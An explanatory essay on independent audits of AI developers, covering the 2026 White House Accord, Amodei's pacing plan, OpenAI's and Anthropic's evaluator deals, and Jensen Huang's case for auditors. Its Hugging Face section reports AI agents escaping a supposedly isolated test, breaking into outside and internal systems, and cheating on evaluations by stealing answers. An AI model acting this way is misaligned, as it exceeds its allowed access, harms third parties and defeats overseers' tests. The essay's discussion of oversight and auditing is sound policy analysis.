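# Independent audits of AI developers as regulation, and why Nvidia endorsed them

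## What an independent audit of an AI developer is

An independent audit of an AI developer is an outside party's check of the company's claims, systems and practices against stated criteria. The auditor examines evidence that the public cannot see and reports a conclusion. Accountants have long done this for company finances, but the practice is still new in AI. The case for it starts from the fact that the public depends on what a handful of companies say about the safety of their products, and for the most part only those companies can check whether it is true.

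In September 2026 the heads of those companies began asking for outside checks themselves. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay promising independent evaluators lasting access to Anthropic's systems, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI, its main competitor, would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that most of the industry depends on, compared such evaluators to financial auditors in remarks reported in ANI's *If you want safe AI make sure labs are in control*. By the end of the month six companies, including Nvidia, had signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments that includes the use of auditors. These executives rarely agree, and it was unclear whether they all had the same kind of checks in mind. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful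 CEOs hit the brakes*, wrote the day after Amodei's essay that the laboratories had yet to show they meant the same thing by oversight.

### The parties to an audit and its parts

An audit involves the company under examination (the auditee), an outside auditor, and the people who rely on the result without seeing the evidence. For AI, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes users, investors, insurers and policymakers in that last group. The paper is the most detailed proposal for such audits so far, and its nearly fifty authors come from universities, research institutes and testing organisations. Some of them work for bodies that would carry out the audits, so they could benefit from the increase in auditing they argue for.

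An audit has four parts: a claim, criteria, evidence and a conclusion. The claim might be a developer's statement that a model undergoing a dangerous test cannot reach the internet. The criteria are the written requirements the auditor judges the company against. Here they might require that the test machines have no route to the outside, and that an alarm reach a staff member within an hour if a model opens one. The evidence could be network records, interviews with engineers, or the auditor's own attempt to reach the internet from the test machines. The conclusion states whether the company met the requirements, on what date and under what conditions.

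Of these parts, criteria are the easiest to overlook. Without them, an expert could spend a month inside a company and form an opinion of it, but nobody could compare that opinion with another expert's opinion of another company. Brundage and colleagues would draw criteria from the developer's published safety policy, regulation and industry best practice. They concede that auditing achieves little unless meaningful standards exist and companies have strong reasons to meet them. Their definition also requires the auditor both to verify the company's claims and to judge its systems and practices against outside standards, whatever it has claimed. If auditors only verified claims, a company could avoid failing an audit by making none.

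Assurance is the degree of confidence that an auditor's conclusion gives to people who cannot see the evidence. It depends heavily on how much the auditor took on trust. An auditor who reads the company's summary of its network records can offer less assurance than one who retrieves the records directly, and Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels on roughly this basis. Assurance also declines over time because developers constantly change their models and the software around them, so a conclusion that was correct when the auditor reached it can mislead within weeks.

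The proposed audits are for frontier developers, meaning companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Brundage and colleagues count a model as frontier if its performance on a broad range of tests is no more than a year behind the best. They prefer this to a threshold of computing power or money because capability tracks the danger more closely. Because the cutoff depends on the best current models, a company that stopped improving its own would drop out of the category in about a year. The definition excludes companies that build products on somebody else's model, unless they substantially extend its abilities. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, fit the scheme poorly, and the proposal leaves most questions about them aside.

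### Who does the checking

A developer's own staff know its models best. They know what the training involved, can run any test they like, and can read records that no outsider will see. But they are not independent. Their company is trying to release products quickly while also deciding whether those products are too dangerous to release. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their questions or sign off early so that a launch can go ahead. They also point to groupthink, the tendency of close-knit teams to keep doubts to themselves. Both problems can arise even when everyone is honest.

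A customer or business partner can also check a developer. A bank that wants to build a service on a model may test it, send the developer a long questionnaire and write conditions into the contract. But the bank has more reason to examine its own risks than anyone else's, and it will probably keep what it learns to itself. Few customers have the expertise to check a developer themselves. This is one of the commercial arguments for audits, because many buyers could rely on one competent examination instead of each attempting its own.

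An independent audit of an AI developer is meant to give a third party with no stake in the company's sales access to information that outsiders usually lack. Most outside assessments of AI still rely on public documents and products that anyone can use. The company can see nearly everything, but its interest in the result makes its own assessment less credible. Elon Musk, who heads SpaceX and its AI business, has suggested that the leading companies test one another's models before release, according to ANI. This would fall short of an independent check. Rivals have the skill and are outsiders of a sort, but they may gain from delaying a competitor's release or from going easy on a company that will soon test their own models.

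Making companies publish everything an auditor needs would not be a good substitute for an audit. Some of that information would help criminals, such as a detailed account of how a model might assist in making a biological weapon or of where its safeguards are weak. Some of it is trade secrets, and much of the rest would mean nothing to a reader without specialist training. More publication would still help, and Brundage and colleagues want it, but they argue that confidential material will matter more as models improve, partly because developers may use their most capable systems only inside the company.

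### Evaluations, red-teaming and government licences

People often use "audit" loosely for several other kinds of scrutiny. One is an evaluation, which tests what a model can do or tends to do. For example, a developer might give a model a hundred hacking problems and count how many it solves. (Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" more widely, for measuring organisations as well as models.) The score can be valuable evidence in an audit, but a published score doesn't show whether the company tested the version it went on to sell, or whether it ran six tests and published only the four that came out well. An auditor can find out, or run the test again.

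In red-teaming, a company hires people to attack its system and report what worked. They try to make the model misbehave or to steal it. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but a red team that finds none is weak evidence that none exist, since it shows only that those particular people failed in the time they had. An auditor might read the red team's report and then check whether the company fixed the weaknesses and whether its own rules required it to.

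Where a government requires a licence, a company may not release its model without one. An auditor cannot block a release and can only report its findings, so the consequences of an unfavourable audit depend on who reads it and what they can do. Government review falls between the two, since officials examine a model but may have no authority to block it. As written, the executive order on AI that President Trump signed in June 2026 provides for this kind of review. Newsday (2026) reported that it lets federal agencies vet the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before release, and that developers take part voluntarily. A government could also make a favourable audit a condition of a licence. Brundage and colleagues present auditing as a complement to regulation and to companies' internal work.

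### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a safety claim much like the one in the example above failed in public. OpenAI (2026) had been measuring how well its models could hack. It ran them as agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer without a person directing each step, and it had deliberately weakened their usual refusal to take part in cyberattacks. The company described the test environment as highly isolated. The agents got out of it, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and datasets, where they took the answers to the test that OpenAI had set them. (Nvidia now owns Hugging Face but did not at the time, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'* noted.)

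Hugging Face detected the intruder and stopped it. The company announced that an autonomous AI system had attacked it and that the model behind the system was unknown, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI took at least a week from the start of the trouble to work out that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. The attack involved roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

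Later accounts described a larger incident. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reported that around 1,200 agents had worked together to cheat on the tests, some of which were impossible to pass honestly. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reported that the unauthorised activity lasted about two months, and that the agents also broke into a cluster of OpenAI's own computers and exposed some of the company's internal data to the internet.

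Experts disagreed about what kind of event this was. In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity researcher at the University of Surrey, said the agent had cheated on a task OpenAI gave it, not gone rogue. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside researchers who later investigated, thought that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, it was more than halfway to a full AI takeover. The disagreement matters less for auditing than it might seem, because on either view OpenAI was wrong about its own containment and took too long to find out.

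The investigation that followed shows how an outside review can fall far short of an audit. OpenAI invited in three researchers from the nonprofits METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control such models. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI confined them to events between July 7 and July 13. They could study the agents' logs only on OpenAI's premises, where they spent six days in all. They saw a great deal that was not public and published 91 pages about it, but they had no agreed criteria for judging OpenAI, and OpenAI had chosen what they would examine. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, told The Indian Express that the investigation had covered a small part of what happened and arguably not the most important part. OpenAI called the collaboration a precedent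 for the industry and said it would use the experience to improve its support for later investigations.

An audit beforehand might not have prevented the break-in. The agents got out through a flaw that even the software's maker had not known about, and an inspector working through a checklist would very likely have missed it. An auditor who asked how soon anyone at OpenAI would notice an escape might have done more good. It seems fairly certain that examining only OpenAI's public products would not have been enough, because one of the models involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

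People drew on this episode in the later argument over audits. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, complained that a sandwich shop has to follow more rules than a company running thousands of agents. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, pointed out that he could not tell whether the incident was unprecedented, because reporting such incidents is voluntary.

### July to December 2026

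OpenAI disclosed the break-in on July 21. A week later, Gold's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* reported that more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately slowing AI development so that safety work can keep up. On August 26, OpenAI published its technical report on the incident, and METR and Redwood published their analysis. Amodei's essay appeared on September 12, Huang spoke in favour of outside evaluators on September 14, and the six companies signed the White House Accord on September 29. On October 22, METR and Redwood released a summary of a separate trial in which each had placed a researcher inside OpenAI to examine its monitoring of agents, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. On December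 3, the White House announced that the six signatories had agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

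## Audits by voluntary commitment: the laboratories and the White House

The December promise to hire auditors grew out of two campaigns that both relied on companies to volunteer but had different aims. Amodei wanted independent evaluators inside the laboratories so that the industry could slow down and prove that it had. The Trump administration wanted the companies to check their own work, with some outside help, so that they could continue at full speed without new regulation.

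### Amodei's plan for slowing down

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were getting good at building their successors. He feared that this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was the Hugging Face break-in. It did little economic damage, but he argued that more capable agents with a similar degree of misalignment (pursuing aims or using means that their developer did not intend) could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within six to twelve months a group of such agents might take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control.

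Amodei proposes pacing, or deliberately slowing improvements in AI capability so that safety work can keep up. He is not asking anyone to stop training models. He thought the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how a dangerous system goes wrong. Now that models can deceive and hack, he thinks an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

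The plan has three steps. Each frontier developer would take in embedded evaluators, outsiders with continuing, employee-like access to its systems. Developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Democratic governments would also try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, mainly China. Anthropic committed to taking in evaluators regardless of what its competitors did, and Amodei asked governments to require other frontier developers to do the same. He conceded that some useful agreements between companies would be legally difficult and would need government support. For example, an agreement between rivals to hold back their products could violate competition law.

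The rest of the plan depends on the evaluators. Suppose the leading developers agreed to spend two months testing each new model before using it for research inside the company. None of them could see whether the others were complying, since internal use leaves no public trace, and each would have reason to suspect its rivals and cheat first. An embedded evaluator could check when training finished, when staff began using the model and what tests they ran in between. The evaluator could then report that the company had complied without revealing how it built the model. *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, quotes Amodei as writing that evaluators could check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts". They would also report incidents and examine both the finished models and how the company trains them.

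The developers currently have no agreed pace, so evaluators can check only each company's own commitments. Early support for the essay settled little. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed it, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Musk's whole endorsement was "Dario is right", as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reported. He thought research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities from the public would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which began in a test inside OpenAI.

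The two governments that matter most to the international part of the plan turned it down. Alberto reported that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that Beijing called the proposal a "Cold War playbook".

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had given METR, an outside evaluator, access to its internal systems. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to those systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models' underlying networks.

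Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reported that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the evaluators as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies and could leak it, but says it will generally try to share it, after an internal review, when the question really calls for it. METR keeps the team's work from its other researchers, including those who collaborate with Anthropic on separate projects.

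Anthropic has no veto over what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices, but it can insist on redactions in narrow categories that they agreed on beforehand. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it may say so publicly without revealing what the passage contained.

METR bargained for these terms. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. According to CNA, a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. The day before the announcement, METR had published its own proposals, which included private interviews with staff and prompt publication. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, METR promised that its report would describe the scope and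 limits of its work at Anthropic.

It is unclear how long the arrangement will last. Amodei promised "ongoing" access and has written of permanent evaluators, but news reports of the agreement do not mention an end date or explain what would happen if Anthropic wanted the team to leave. On October 20 and November 5, METR published reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August risk report, the company's written case for how dangerous its models are. By then, METR's list of publications included nothing it described as the embedded team's work.

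Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing only the risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic plans an intermediate level of access, under which evaluators would receive more information than SecureBio does and could publish without approval, subject to redactions that they could dispute publicly. It is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic is in talks with Hugging Face, a subsidiary of Nvidia, which under an agreement would be evaluating one of the industry's largest users of chips.

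Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to bank examiners. A large bank knows its own risks better than any outside observer, so regulators station examiners in its offices to catch dangerous risk-taking early. Clubic noted that Anthropic admits the parallel is imperfect. The comparison works well for daily access, because in both cases the outsider is present while people make decisions and can ask about them. It is much weaker on power. Bank examiners answer to a public authority, the bank cannot choose them or send them home, and the regulator can order the bank to change its conduct. METR is at Anthropic by invitation and can only publish. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs pointed out in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the scale also differs, since large banks get whole teams of examiners who follow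 procedures established over decades.

### OpenAI's pledge and what followed

On the day Amodei's essay appeared, Altman pledged to give evaluators the same employee-like access. Two months later, on November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four research organisations. California had just sued the company over what the state's attorney general described as 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

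Apollo Research will place six people inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company, and whether its safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards for success. Transluce has six weeks to examine how good OpenAI's own alignment tests are and what they miss. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some of what it learns.

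Depending on the task, OpenAI offers source code, training data, monitoring systems and unreleased models. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may not demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But according to the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. The rule has a reasonable motive, since an engineer's offhand remark may be wrong, but it gives OpenAI a say over the evidence that is hardest to get elsewhere. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

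This is well short of what Altman promised. thezvi observed that the engagements are brief, that the assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that none of the four will check whether the company follows its own safety practices. That check was the evaluators' first purpose in Amodei's plan. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) added that OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo may speak to and must approve in advance the models, documents and researchers that Transluce sees. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed in October.

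Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired called the agreements a retreat. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already publicly committed to it. The published terms largely support the researchers, though people in a dispute with a former employer may judge it harshly. In OpenAI's defense, it described this as a first phase and intends a further assessment by Transluce in early 2027, lasting about eight weeks and with broader access.

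When OpenAI announced the assessments, it linked them to its commitments under the White House Accord but, as thezvi noticed, did not mention Altman's pledge. This was convenient for OpenAI, because the Accord is much easier to satisfy than the pledge.

### The text of the White House Accord

The Accord fits on one page. Trump signed it with six executives: Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Amodei, Musk and Huang. Others came to the White House that day but did not sign, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The Accord is worded as a joint statement by the companies, which declare that "each of our companies are committed to doing this" whether or not anyone requires it.

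The signatories agreed to four layers of "controls and audits", most of which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quoted:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and after release. It pays particular attention to cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and makes sure that its models do not break into other systems.
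2. A team inside the company checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it turns up.
3. An independent external "auditor or evaluator" also assesses whether the monitoring works.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company deals with what they find.

This structure is sensible, and much of it would be familiar to anyone who has worked in a large bank. Its weakness is that the outside auditor has to judge whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. If a developer sets an alarm to sound once a model has been loose on the internet for three days, and the alarm sounds on the third day, an auditor could give the developer a clean report because the control operated as intended.

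The signatories also did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out. They will meet regularly to work out standards among themselves. They did not define who qualifies as an "auditor or evaluator", so the term could cover a firm that runs a few tests on a finished model and never examines the company that built it. The auditor reports to the board committee and has no duty to inform the public or the government. The agreement has no legal force and no penalty for breaking it, although the signatories allowed that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

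None of the four layers concerns the pace of development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the Accord advocated steps similar to his own proposal for embedded evaluators. This overstates the similarity, because although both would bring in outsiders, the Accord does not promise them the same access as employees or a right to publish.

### The December timetable

The administration assigned the follow-up to an AI task force, which had adopted its charter by mid-October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). Task force members met the signatories on December 3 and set dates. By December 31, when the auditors are due, each company is also to form its internal team and announce how it will put its controls in place. By January 31, 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls. They will also "aim" to have a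 board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to CNA.

The companies must hire their auditors a month before they need to have any standards for an auditor to apply, so an auditor who starts work in January could have none for the first few weeks. The White House described these as "internal standards", which suggests that each company may write its own.

The White House statement, as CNA reported it, did not name any auditors. OpenAI has its four assessors and Anthropic has METR, and each company could present these arrangements as meeting the deadline. Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX (which now includes Musk's xAI) had apparently not named an auditor by December 6, when Stan (2026) reported on the timetable in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

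### The case for self-policing

Trump presented the Accord as proof that the industry can govern itself. He praised its "tremendous self-policing", compared the page to a constitution and called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The reasoning is that whoever builds a technology should answer for it and is best placed to control it. Even Amodei, who wants legislation, has argued that companies should set standards together in the meantime because laws take time and AI is moving quickly.

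Sacks has also argued that the laboratories were already free to slow down. If Anthropic's leaders believe they are going too fast, they can train their next model more slowly without a treaty, an evaluator or an act of Congress. This is awkward for Amodei because METR concluded in November that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that the review, which was separate from the embedded team's work, showed why outside evaluators were useful. He accepted that Anthropic's heavy redactions made the review harder for others to check.

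Amodei replies that a company slowing down alone would achieve little, because it would fall behind less careful competitors and dangerous systems would arrive at about the same time anyway. If all the leading developers slowed together, they could gain time for safety work without giving up their commercial position. Each might sincerely prefer this but still be unwilling to go first for fear of falling behind. Sacks is right that any one company is free to slow down, but that does not mean the companies are free to do so together, particularly if competition law restricts such coordination.

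### Whether the promises would hold

If competition makes it hard for one company to slow down alone, it may also make it hard to keep a promise once a rival pulls ahead. Under President Biden, leading developers promised the White House that they would publish reports on all significant new models. In 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published its safety test results, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without the usual safety document, according to Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*. Some people defended the companies by arguing that the pledge did not require them to release the documents at the same time as the models.

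Anthropic's 2023 safety policy graded models by how dangerous they were, and the company promised to define the fourth grade before any model reached the third. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with the protections required for the third grade, it had set out general thresholds for the fourth but not the detailed warning signs it had promised. A spokesperson said the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*.

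In these cases the companies used the room the wording left them, or changed the wording, without openly renouncing anything. OpenAI's terms for evaluators seem to be weakening in the same way, from employee-like access in September to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use" in November. If the Accord fails, it will probably fail this way too, because its terms are so loose that a company could do very little and still claim to comply.

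The reply is that companies now have more reason to keep their promises. Six have made the same commitments in public, so each has less reason to fear that it alone is bearing the expense, and any that backs out will stand out. Amodei thinks competition can also improve safety. He writes that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but objects that Anthropic pursues it while racing to build superintelligence, and so draws others into that race. Amodei admits that a company has the most influence when it leads, and that leading speeds up the whole field.

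Investors could also help hold companies to their promises, since Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and companies that mislead shareholders risk lawsuits. Anthropic's leaked prospectus warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Basu, who also reported that Altman would delay OpenAI's own share sale until the company could "make confident safety decisions". But the prospectus also sets out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and OpenAI was reportedly trying to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Investors who buy at those prices are paying for growth, and may well care about it more than about how thorough an audit is.

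All these consequences depend on somebody finding out. METR could publish the fact if Anthropic quietly dropped a safeguard, whereas the Accord would require Meta's auditor to tell a committee of Meta's board, and perhaps nobody else. So the right to publish probably does more to make a company keep its commitments than the number of signatures does. But that right lasts only as long as the company keeps its evaluators. The embarrassment of dismissing them is a real deterrent, though a company that felt it was losing to its competitors might accept it.

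Amodei does not seem to think voluntary commitments are enough. He told reporters at the White House that the Accord was only "a start", and he had already called for mandatory testing in June. In November he outlined a law that would include embedded evaluators, testing and auditing, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

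## Nvidia's case for auditors without a slowdown

Amodei and Jensen Huang signed the same Accord, but they want outside auditors for nearly opposite reasons. Amodei wants developers to be able to prove they have slowed down. Huang thinks a company that controls its work and tests its products doesn't need to slow down, and he sees outside auditors as a normal part of running such a company.

Huang first made this case at the All-In Summit, a technology investors' conference in Los Angeles, two days after Amodei's essay appeared. By then the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft had all said in some form that the industry should slow down. Huang was the first of their peers to oppose them, according to Infobae's *El jefe de Nvidia rechazó frenar la IA con Trump en altavoz* (2026), and he shared the stage with critics of Amodei's plan. He repeated the case to CBS News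 later that week and argued it at greater length in an interview with Ezra Klein of The New York Times on September 23.

### Control, release and containment

Huang told the All-In audience that safe AI first requires the laboratories building it to be in control and have good tests for it. He didn't entirely dismiss the recent alarms. When asked about a researcher who had just publicly resigned from Anthropic, accusing AI companies of gambling with people's lives, Huang called it brave to speak up, according to the transcript in 虎嗅网's *黄仁勋最新Allin现场对话录，揭秘 AI 时代的权力图谱与生存法则* (2026). But if a laboratory had lost control, he suspected the cause was an awkward transition from research to engineering. Failed experiments are routine in research, but an engineering company has customers who depend on the result, so it needs procedures that a research group can do without. When something goes wrong,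 Huang wants the laboratory to find the root cause and change the process so that it doesn't happen again, as engineers do after any accident.

Huang therefore has a rule about release, which he stated to Klein as "If your product is not ready to ship, don't ship the product," as quoted by Dina (2026), in *Don't ship the product*. He applies the same rule to recursive self-improvement, the process that worries Amodei most. At the summit, Huang described it as a set of sensible techniques, such as reinforcement learning and training on data that models generate. He said a company may use them internally but must evaluate and test anything it releases, according to 龙 (2026), in *黄仁勋发声：“AI末日论”是“不讲科学的哗众取宠*.

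Huang has a separate rule for experiments, such as the internal test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. According to Dina, he told Klein that the incident had exposed engineering problems in containment, which requires testers to isolate agents properly, and in alignment, by which he meant setting limits on how an agent may pursue its goal. If the laboratories say they cannot contain their experiments, "the answer is that we have to shut the labs down", Tom's Hardware quoted him as saying, because the damage to humanity would be too great.

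This may have little effect, although it appears harsher than anything in Amodei's essay, because it applies only to a laboratory that admits it can't contain its experiments. OpenAI thought its test environment was highly isolated until its agents got out. Somebody other than the laboratory would have to judge whether the containment works, which, given Huang's own premises, is probably the best reason for outside auditors.

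### Existing law and outside auditors

Huang expects existing law to provide most of the discipline for AI developers. He told Klein that companies that ship unsafe products face civil and possibly criminal liability, and he summed up his view of regulation as "we have lots of laws and regulations. Apply it." According to Whiteside's *How Jensen Huang sees AI safety, innovation*, he had told CBS News that governments should not write new rules for AI until a gap in the existing ones is clear.

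Courts can apply liability law without anyone predicting how the next accident will happen, and the company that knows most about the product pays for its mistakes. But liability mostly comes after the harm, and the injured party has to know whom to sue, which Hugging Face at first did not. Liability also deters less when the possible damage far exceeds what the company could pay.

Auditors could fill part of this gap by finding weaknesses before anyone is hurt. Huang said at the summit that third-party evaluators would be "no different than financial control". He thinks auditors don't need to know Nvidia's business as well as Nvidia does, because "they just have to ask the right questions", as ANI quoted him. An auditor who couldn't build a secure test environment can still ask who gets the alarm when an agent leaves it, when someone last tested the alarm, and where the record of that test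 is, and can notice if the record is missing. This will not work for every question, such as whether a model is hiding its abilities. AI auditors also so far lack settled standards like the accounting standards that financial auditors work from.

Huang also agreed with a suggestion that there should be several auditors, because a single one could come under someone's influence. He did not explain whether each laboratory should have several auditors or pick one from a competitive market. Two auditors examining the same laboratory can catch each other's mistakes, but a laboratory choosing among competing auditors may choose the most lenient.

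### The 80/20 comparison

Huang's main evidence that the laboratories could do better is his own company. By his account, Nvidia puts about 80% of its effort into verification and 20% into design, while most laboratories put 80% into making their models more capable. He expects the laboratories' split to reverse. 董's *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火，安全问题可以靠工程解决* gives the Nvidia figure as a share of research and development resources and adds that, in Huang's view, the laboratories spend the remaining 20% on safety evaluation.

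Verification in the chip business means checking, largely by simulation, that a design meets its specification before a factory makes it. Chip companies spend heavily on this because they usually can't repair finished silicon, and a serious error can delay a chip by months and require a new production run. A company that offers its model over the internet can change it the day somebody finds a fault, so it has had less reason to find every fault beforehand. Being able to fix faults later is a weaker excuse when agents can break into another company's computers over a weekend, and it never applied to open-weight models, which their developers can't recall.

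Huang does not think this checking slows development. According to 董, he told Klein that an unsafe technology is not an advanced one, and that safety, alignment and evaluation are part of technical progress. This lets him call the choice between speed and safety a false one, since a laboratory that evaluates more is not falling behind if evaluation is part of building the product.

Huang's numbers support his case for avoiding a slowdown less well than he suggests. Suppose a laboratory devotes 80 units of effort to capability and 20 to evaluation. If it reversed that ratio without growing, capability work would fall by three quarters, to 20 units, which would probably slow it down a great deal. To keep all 80 units of capability work, it would need 320 units of evaluation, making the laboratory four times as large. Huang also told Klein that the computing power used for evaluation could grow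 tenfold. If evaluation effort as a whole grew tenfold, to 200 units, the reversed ratio would allow 50 units of capability work, fewer than the current 80. He may not have meant these figures to be combined, and computing power is only part of a laboratory's effort. Still, a laboratory that followed his advice would have to either develop new capabilities more slowly or buy far more of the computing power that Nvidia sells.

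The comparison is also weak because a chip has a specification, so its verifiers know what they are checking for and roughly when they have finished. Nobody has written a complete specification for a general-purpose model, and a laboratory could spend 80% of its budget on tests and still miss the behaviour that matters. The percentage would also be a poor audit criterion, because a company could raise it by reclassifying work it already does. Huang did not explain how he arrived at the figure for the laboratories, so it is best taken as an engineer's impression that they test too little, which the summer's incidents make plausible.

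### What Huang endorsed

Huang endorsed outside auditors in principle. He was fairly tentative at the All-In Summit, where he introduced the subject with "if we would like to have third party evaluators" and said there were many ways to solve the problem. He was firmer when Klein asked him about the letter in which employees of AI companies had called for a slowdown. Huang rejected its main argument but backed other parts of the letter, including third-party safety auditors.

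Huang then did more for the idea than he had promised in interviews. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta approached him about a set of principles that the big AI companies could all accept, and Huang helped recruit other companies, according to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026), which retells a Semafor report. The result was the White House Accord. By signing it, Huang also promised an external auditor for Nvidia, which develops its own AI models for uses such as self-driving cars and protein design.

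In these interviews he left nearly all the practical questions open, including what an auditor should be allowed to see, which criteria it should apply, whether it could publish its findings and what should follow from a bad report. His description would fit both METR's team inside Anthropic and a firm that spent a week asking questions and reported privately to the board. 董 also reported that he said Nvidia would never supply computing power to a system that people had not helped to evaluate. Taken literally, this would let Nvidia enforce evaluation on its customers, but 董 did not describe any means of doing so, and the remark may have been only a figure of speech.

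Neither Huang nor Nvidia appears to have publicly supported a legal duty for AI developers to undergo audits. The closest statement is a sentence in the Accord, quoted in AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, that it may over time make sense to turn its steps into law, but this does not oblige any signatory to support a bill. Huang's own remarks lean against such a duty, since he wants proof of a gap in existing law before anyone writes new rules. He does not oppose all regulation, though, and told Klein, "I'm not against laws and regulations. I'm against, currently, the distraction." Someone might persuade him that the lack of any duty to let auditors in is such a gap.

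Huang had a chance to go further in December, shortly after he returned as chief executive after briefly resigning. He met leaders of two House committees behind closed doors on December 1 and testified to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3. The lawmakers wanted to know how Nvidia's most advanced chips were reaching China, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026), and his opening remarks were very similar both times.

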